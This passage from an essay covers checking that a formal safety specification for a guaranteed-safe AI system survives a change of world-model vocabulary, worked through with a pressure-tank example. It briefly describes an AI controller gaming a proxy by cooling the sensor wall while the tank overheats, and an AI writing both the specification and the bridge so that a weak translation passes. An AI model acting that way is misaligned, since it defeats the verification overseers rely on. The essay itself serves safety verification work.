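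The proposal closest to a check on translations comes from work on version control. Topos Institute's *Structure-aware version control via observational bridge types* (2024) treats a change to a file's type as a correspondence between old files and new ones. If the new type has an extra field, an old file corresponds to every new file that agrees with it on the shared fields. After two changes in a row, an old file corresponds to a final one if some intermediate file corresponds to both. An author can also lock part of the data, so that a change is allowed only if that part stays the same. For the tank, we could lock the verdict "safe" or "unsafe", so that an old record may correspond to a new one only if both specifications give the same verdict. The proposal is still a research idea, because the proof assistant it is written for lacks a feature it needs.

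*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent re-evaluate how well it satisfies a fixed specification whenever it updates its world model. If the safety margin gets too small, the verifier can reject the update or send the agent to collect more data. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) sorts work on specifications into translating ordinary language into formulas, writing descriptions for planning programs, and training a model to follow stated principles. None of this work translates a formal specification from one vocabulary to another.

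ARIA has since cut most of the theory teams from the programme's main project and kept the work on Libkind and Myers's theory, according to Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025). Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes the plan as of May 2026, which includes a database that stores versions of models, specifications and proofs. The database accepts a change only with a proof that the change breaks no constraint. The programme is due to end in 2027. None of these publications reports a full check of a translated safety specification on a guaranteed-safe AI system, and we found none elsewhere.

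### Four steps for the tank

The tools for a check already exist, and we can assemble them for the tank. The old specification is Hot → Open. The new world model has the axioms TopHot → HighPressure and BottomHot → HighPressure, and someone has proposed a new specification. The check has four steps:

1. Write bridge axioms that state how the old symbols relate to the new ones. Here the bridge is Hot ↔ (TopHot ∨ BottomHot).
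2. Prove that the bridge axioms are conservative over the new world model.
3. Prove, from the new world model and the bridge axioms, that the old and new specifications are equivalent.
4. Show that the new world model neither proves nor refutes the new specification by itself.

The bridge should cover every symbol in the old specification, including those that keep their names. Suppose the old valve reported "open" as soon as it started to move, while the new one reports it only when fully open. If the engineers use one symbol, Open, for both, they assume, without noticing it, that the two reports agree. They can avoid this by renaming the old symbol OldOpen and writing OldOpen ↔ Open as a bridge axiom, which somebody then has to defend. We will assume the valve hasn't changed and keep the name Open.

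Step 2 checks that the bridge connects the vocabularies without assuming anything about the plant. This takes no work if each old symbol has one explicit definition in the new terms, since definitions always have a retraction. A bridge with two definitions of the same symbol may fail. For example, Hot ↔ TopHot and Hot ↔ BottomHot together imply TopHot ↔ BottomHot, which doesn't follow from the new world model. If nobody noticed, all three readings of Hot would be equivalent in step 3, and every translation based on them would pass.

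For step 3, we can list the ten states that the new world model allows at a single moment. Eight have high pressure, and two have normal pressure, which requires both parts of the tank to be cold. Under the bridge, the old specification forbids the three states in which at least one part of the tank is hot and the valve is shut, so a correct translation has to forbid the same three.

| Proposed specification | States forbidden | Result of step 3 |
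|---|---|---|
| (TopHot ∨ BottomHot) → Open | 3 | Equivalent |
| TopHot → Open | 2 | Too weak: the valve may be shut when only the bottom is hot |
| (TopHot ∧ BottomHot) → Open | 1 | Too weak: the valve may be shut when only one part is hot |
| HighPressure → Open | 4 | Too strict: the valve must also open when the tank is cold but the pressure is high |

The earlier checks accepted both weaker translations because we tested each one with the reading of Hot that it came from. The bridge fixes one reading of Hot before anyone looks at the proposed specification, so we test every translation with that same reading.

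Whoever writes the new specification shouldn't also write the bridge. An AI system that wrote both could get TopHot → Open to pass by choosing the bridge Hot ↔ TopHot. It could do this without being deceptive, since a single misunderstanding about the old sensor would produce both errors. It's better if someone who knows the old instruments writes the bridge first.

The proof in step 3 should not use the old world model. Suppose the engineers discover that a leaking tank can be hot at normal pressure, so they drop both axioms from the new world model. Someone then proposes the specification

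((TopHot ∨ BottomHot) ∧ HighPressure) → Open.

The translation allows a hot, leaking tank to keep its valve shut, so it is weaker than the original. But if we add the old axiom Hot → HighPressure to the premises, we can prove the two equivalent, because the old axiom rules out the only case in which they differ. The engineers dropped that axiom because it was false, so no proof should depend on it.

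Step 4 repeats the earlier precaution against vacuous specifications, in which the engineers find one model where the new specification is true and one where it is false. The tank should be hot in both. If the new world model implies that the valve is always shut, the specification is false when the tank is hot and true when it is cold. The world model then neither proves nor refutes the specification, but no controller could protect a hot tank. Looking for a model with a hot tank and an open valve exposes the problem, because no such model exists.

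A specification with several requirements also needs a separate test for each. Suppose one rule covers pump failures and another covers a valve. If the new world model rules out pump failures, the pump rule becomes vacuous. A single test of the whole specification would still pass, because the valve rule isn't provable from the world model, and so neither is the whole specification.

For the tank, the full check consists of one definition, a short proof in each direction and two example states. Because the bridge is a definition, the engineers do not need the general search for additions.

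The check has to be weaker when the new variables don't determine the old ones, as with the sensor that tripped somewhere between 88 and 92 °C. A bridge that states only this range passes step 2, because we can map Hot to kelvin > 363.15. But no specification about the thermometer can pass step 3, because the bridge doesn't settle whether Hot is true within that range. The engineers can then require only one direction of the equivalence, that the new specification implies the old one. The rule that opens the valve above 88 °C passes this weaker test.

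### A better world model should say new things

The four steps don't require the new world model to be conservative over the *old* one. Engineers usually replace a world model because they have learned something, and much of what they learn can be stated in the old vocabulary. Requiring conservativity would rule out these additions, although it would also have caught the model in which the tank is never hot.

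Suppose they find that heat is the only cause of high pressure in this tank. They add the axiom

HighPressure → (TopHot ∨ BottomHot)

to the new world model. With the bridge, this implies HighPressure → Hot, which the old world model didn't prove. A rule that the new model must be conservative over the old would force them to reject a true and useful discovery. The discovery also changes the result of step 3 for HighPressure → Open. That specification was too strict because it also covered a cold tank at high pressure, but such a tank can no longer occur, so it is now an exact translation. The engineers could run the valve from the pressure gauge alone.

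Requiring the new world model to keep everything from the old one would be equally wrong. The engineers who found the leak were right to drop the link between heat and pressure. The safety specification still translates exactly as (TopHot ∨ BottomHot) → Open, but some proofs about controllers no longer work. In the old model, a controller that opened the valve at high pressure was provably safe, because a hot tank always had high pressure. In the new model, the same controller may leave the valve shut on a hot, leaking tank. Even when the translation is exact, the verifier still has to show that the controller meets the requirement.

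Comparing the world models is still worthwhile if the result is a list for people to review. Jung and colleagues call a sentence in the shared vocabulary a *witness sentence* if it is compatible with one theory but not with the other. For the discovery about pressure, one witness is "at some moment the pressure is high and the tank is not hot". For the faulty model, it is "at some moment the tank is hot". An engineer can see at once that the first situation should be excluded and the second should not, although both witnesses come from the same kind of failed check.

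Axioms that a translation adds to a world model need closer checking than axioms it drops. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, to allow too much rather than too little. An added axiom rules out situations that the verifier would otherwise have to check, so the engineers need evidence that those situations can't happen. Dropping an axiom leaves the verifier more situations to check, so it may fail to find a proof, but any proof it does find covers more situations. Engineers would call a model that allows too much "conservative", which is almost the opposite of what logicians mean by a conservative extension.

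### Bounds on the probability of harm

So far the safety specification has required the valve to be open whenever the tank is hot. Real valves sometimes fail, so a realistic specification would limit how often the tank may be hot with its valve shut. Suppose the limit is 0.015% of days. In the old world model, the tank gets hot on 1.1% of days and the valve then fails to open 1% of the time. The probability of harm is 1.1% × 1% = 0.011%, which is within the limit.

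Two new world models, A and B, differ only in how often the top and bottom are hot together. In both, the top is hot on 1% of days, the bottom is hot on 1% of days, and the valve still fails on 1% of the days when the tank is hot.

| Share of days | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the top is hot | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Only the bottom is hot | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Both are hot | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Hot, according to the bridge | 1.1% | 1.9% |
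| Hot with the valve shut | 0.011% | 0.019% |

Model A meets the limit and model B doesn't, but the four steps can't distinguish them because they check only which states are possible, and those are the same in both. The translation of the rule is fine, since "Hot with the valve shut on at most 0.015% of days" becomes the same limit for "top or bottom hot with the valve shut". But the old calculation still holds only for a model like A.

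To reuse the old figure, the engineers have to show that the map from new states to old ones preserves probabilities, meaning that the probability of each old state equals the total probability of the new states that map to it. The probabilities of the three ways of being hot add up to 1.1% in model A, which matches the old probability of Hot, but to 1.9% in model B, which does not. If only the upper limit matters, the engineers just need to show that the new states that count as harmful have a total probability below the limit.

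Probabilities can also match on each day but be wrong over several days. Suppose a tank that is hot only at the top has a 10% chance of still being hot the next day, while a tank that is hot at the bottom has a 50% chance because the bottom cools slowly. No single figure in the old vocabulary is right for both. An estimate of 30%, for example, would understate the risk of a long hot spell that starts at the bottom. The old vocabulary can still describe the tank safely with a range of 10% to 50% if the verifier proves the limit on harm for every value in the range.

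ARIA's call for proposals follows the same approach, which it takes from the computer scientist Jeannette Wing. A system description covers a class of probabilistic models, and the limit has to hold for each of them. Dalrymple and colleagues give a condition for a coarse model to be a *sound abstraction* of a detailed one. If we take a step in the detailed model and then describe the result coarsely, the coarse model must have allowed that result. The range of 10% to 50% satisfies this condition for the tank's temperature, but the single figure of 30% doesn't.

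Probabilities per moment need particular care when the moments change. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the chance that a world model is wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification for n steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Take ε to be one in a million and run the tank for a day:

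- With one step per minute, n is 1,440, and the result is about 99.86%.
- With one step per second, n is 86,400, and the result is about 91.7%.

If a team shortens the time step from a minute to a second and copies the bound ε, "one in a million per step", into the new specification, the allowed risk per day grows from 0.14% to 8.3%. To keep the same daily risk, the team has to divide ε by about 60. A translation that only renames symbols would leave ε unchanged.

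Some limits are also comparative, such as one of Ammann's examples, an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The map then has to preserve probabilities both with and without the controller. The probabilities without it are harder to check, because a plant that always runs with its controller produces no data about what would happen without one.

### What the engineers still have to trust

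Ammann expects that as machines do more of the proving, trust will be concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people will have to audit both. For a translated specification, the most obvious of these assumptions is the bridge. If the old sensor sat under the lid and never registered heat at the bottom, the correct bridge is Hot ↔ TopHot. "Top only" then passes the four steps, and "top or bottom" fails as too strict. Both bridges pass step 2, so no proof can show which one is right.

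The engineers can leave the old sensor in place for a while and compare its record with the new ones. If the old sensor doesn't trigger on a day when only the bottom is hot, the "top or bottom" bridge is wrong. But if the top and bottom are always hot together, even a year of records can't distinguish between the three interpretations, and the engineers may have to heat one part of the tank on purpose. If the old sensor is already gone, they have to rely on drawings, manuals and the memory of whoever installed it.

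This may become harder with learned components. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss specifications in which neural networks tie a human concept such as "harm" to physical states. A bridge could likewise define Hot as "the network gives a score above 0.5 for the readings of the new sensors". This definition passes step 2 automatically because it is explicit. But nobody can tell whether it is right by reading it, so the evidence for it has to come from testing, which the proofs were supposed to improve on.

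The original specification may also have been wrong. The engineers chose Hot → Open because a hot tank might explode, so the sensor was a *proxy* for that danger. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may work in ordinary conditions and fail when a capable system optimizes for it. For example, a controller rewarded for saving gas might learn to cool the wall around the sensor and keep the valve shut while the rest of the tank overheats. An exact translation carries this weakness to the new plant, although a second sensor may make it harder to exploit.

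A change of vocabulary is nevertheless a good opportunity to find such mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ, and a failed proof in step 3 often leads to such a case. A plant operator can answer "Is it acceptable for the valve to be shut when only the bottom is hot?" without knowing any logic. If the answer shows that the old rule was never what anyone wanted, the engineers should change the specification openly and record the change separately from the translation.

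Finally, the new world model has to be true, or at least allow everything that can happen. A monitor can detect some errors by comparing the plant with the model, as with the hot tank at normal pressure, but it can't detect errors about things nobody measures. If the relief valve's outlet pipe freezes, the valve may be open while no gas escapes. Neither vocabulary has a symbol for this, so the old and new specifications are equivalent and both satisfied while the pressure keeps rising.
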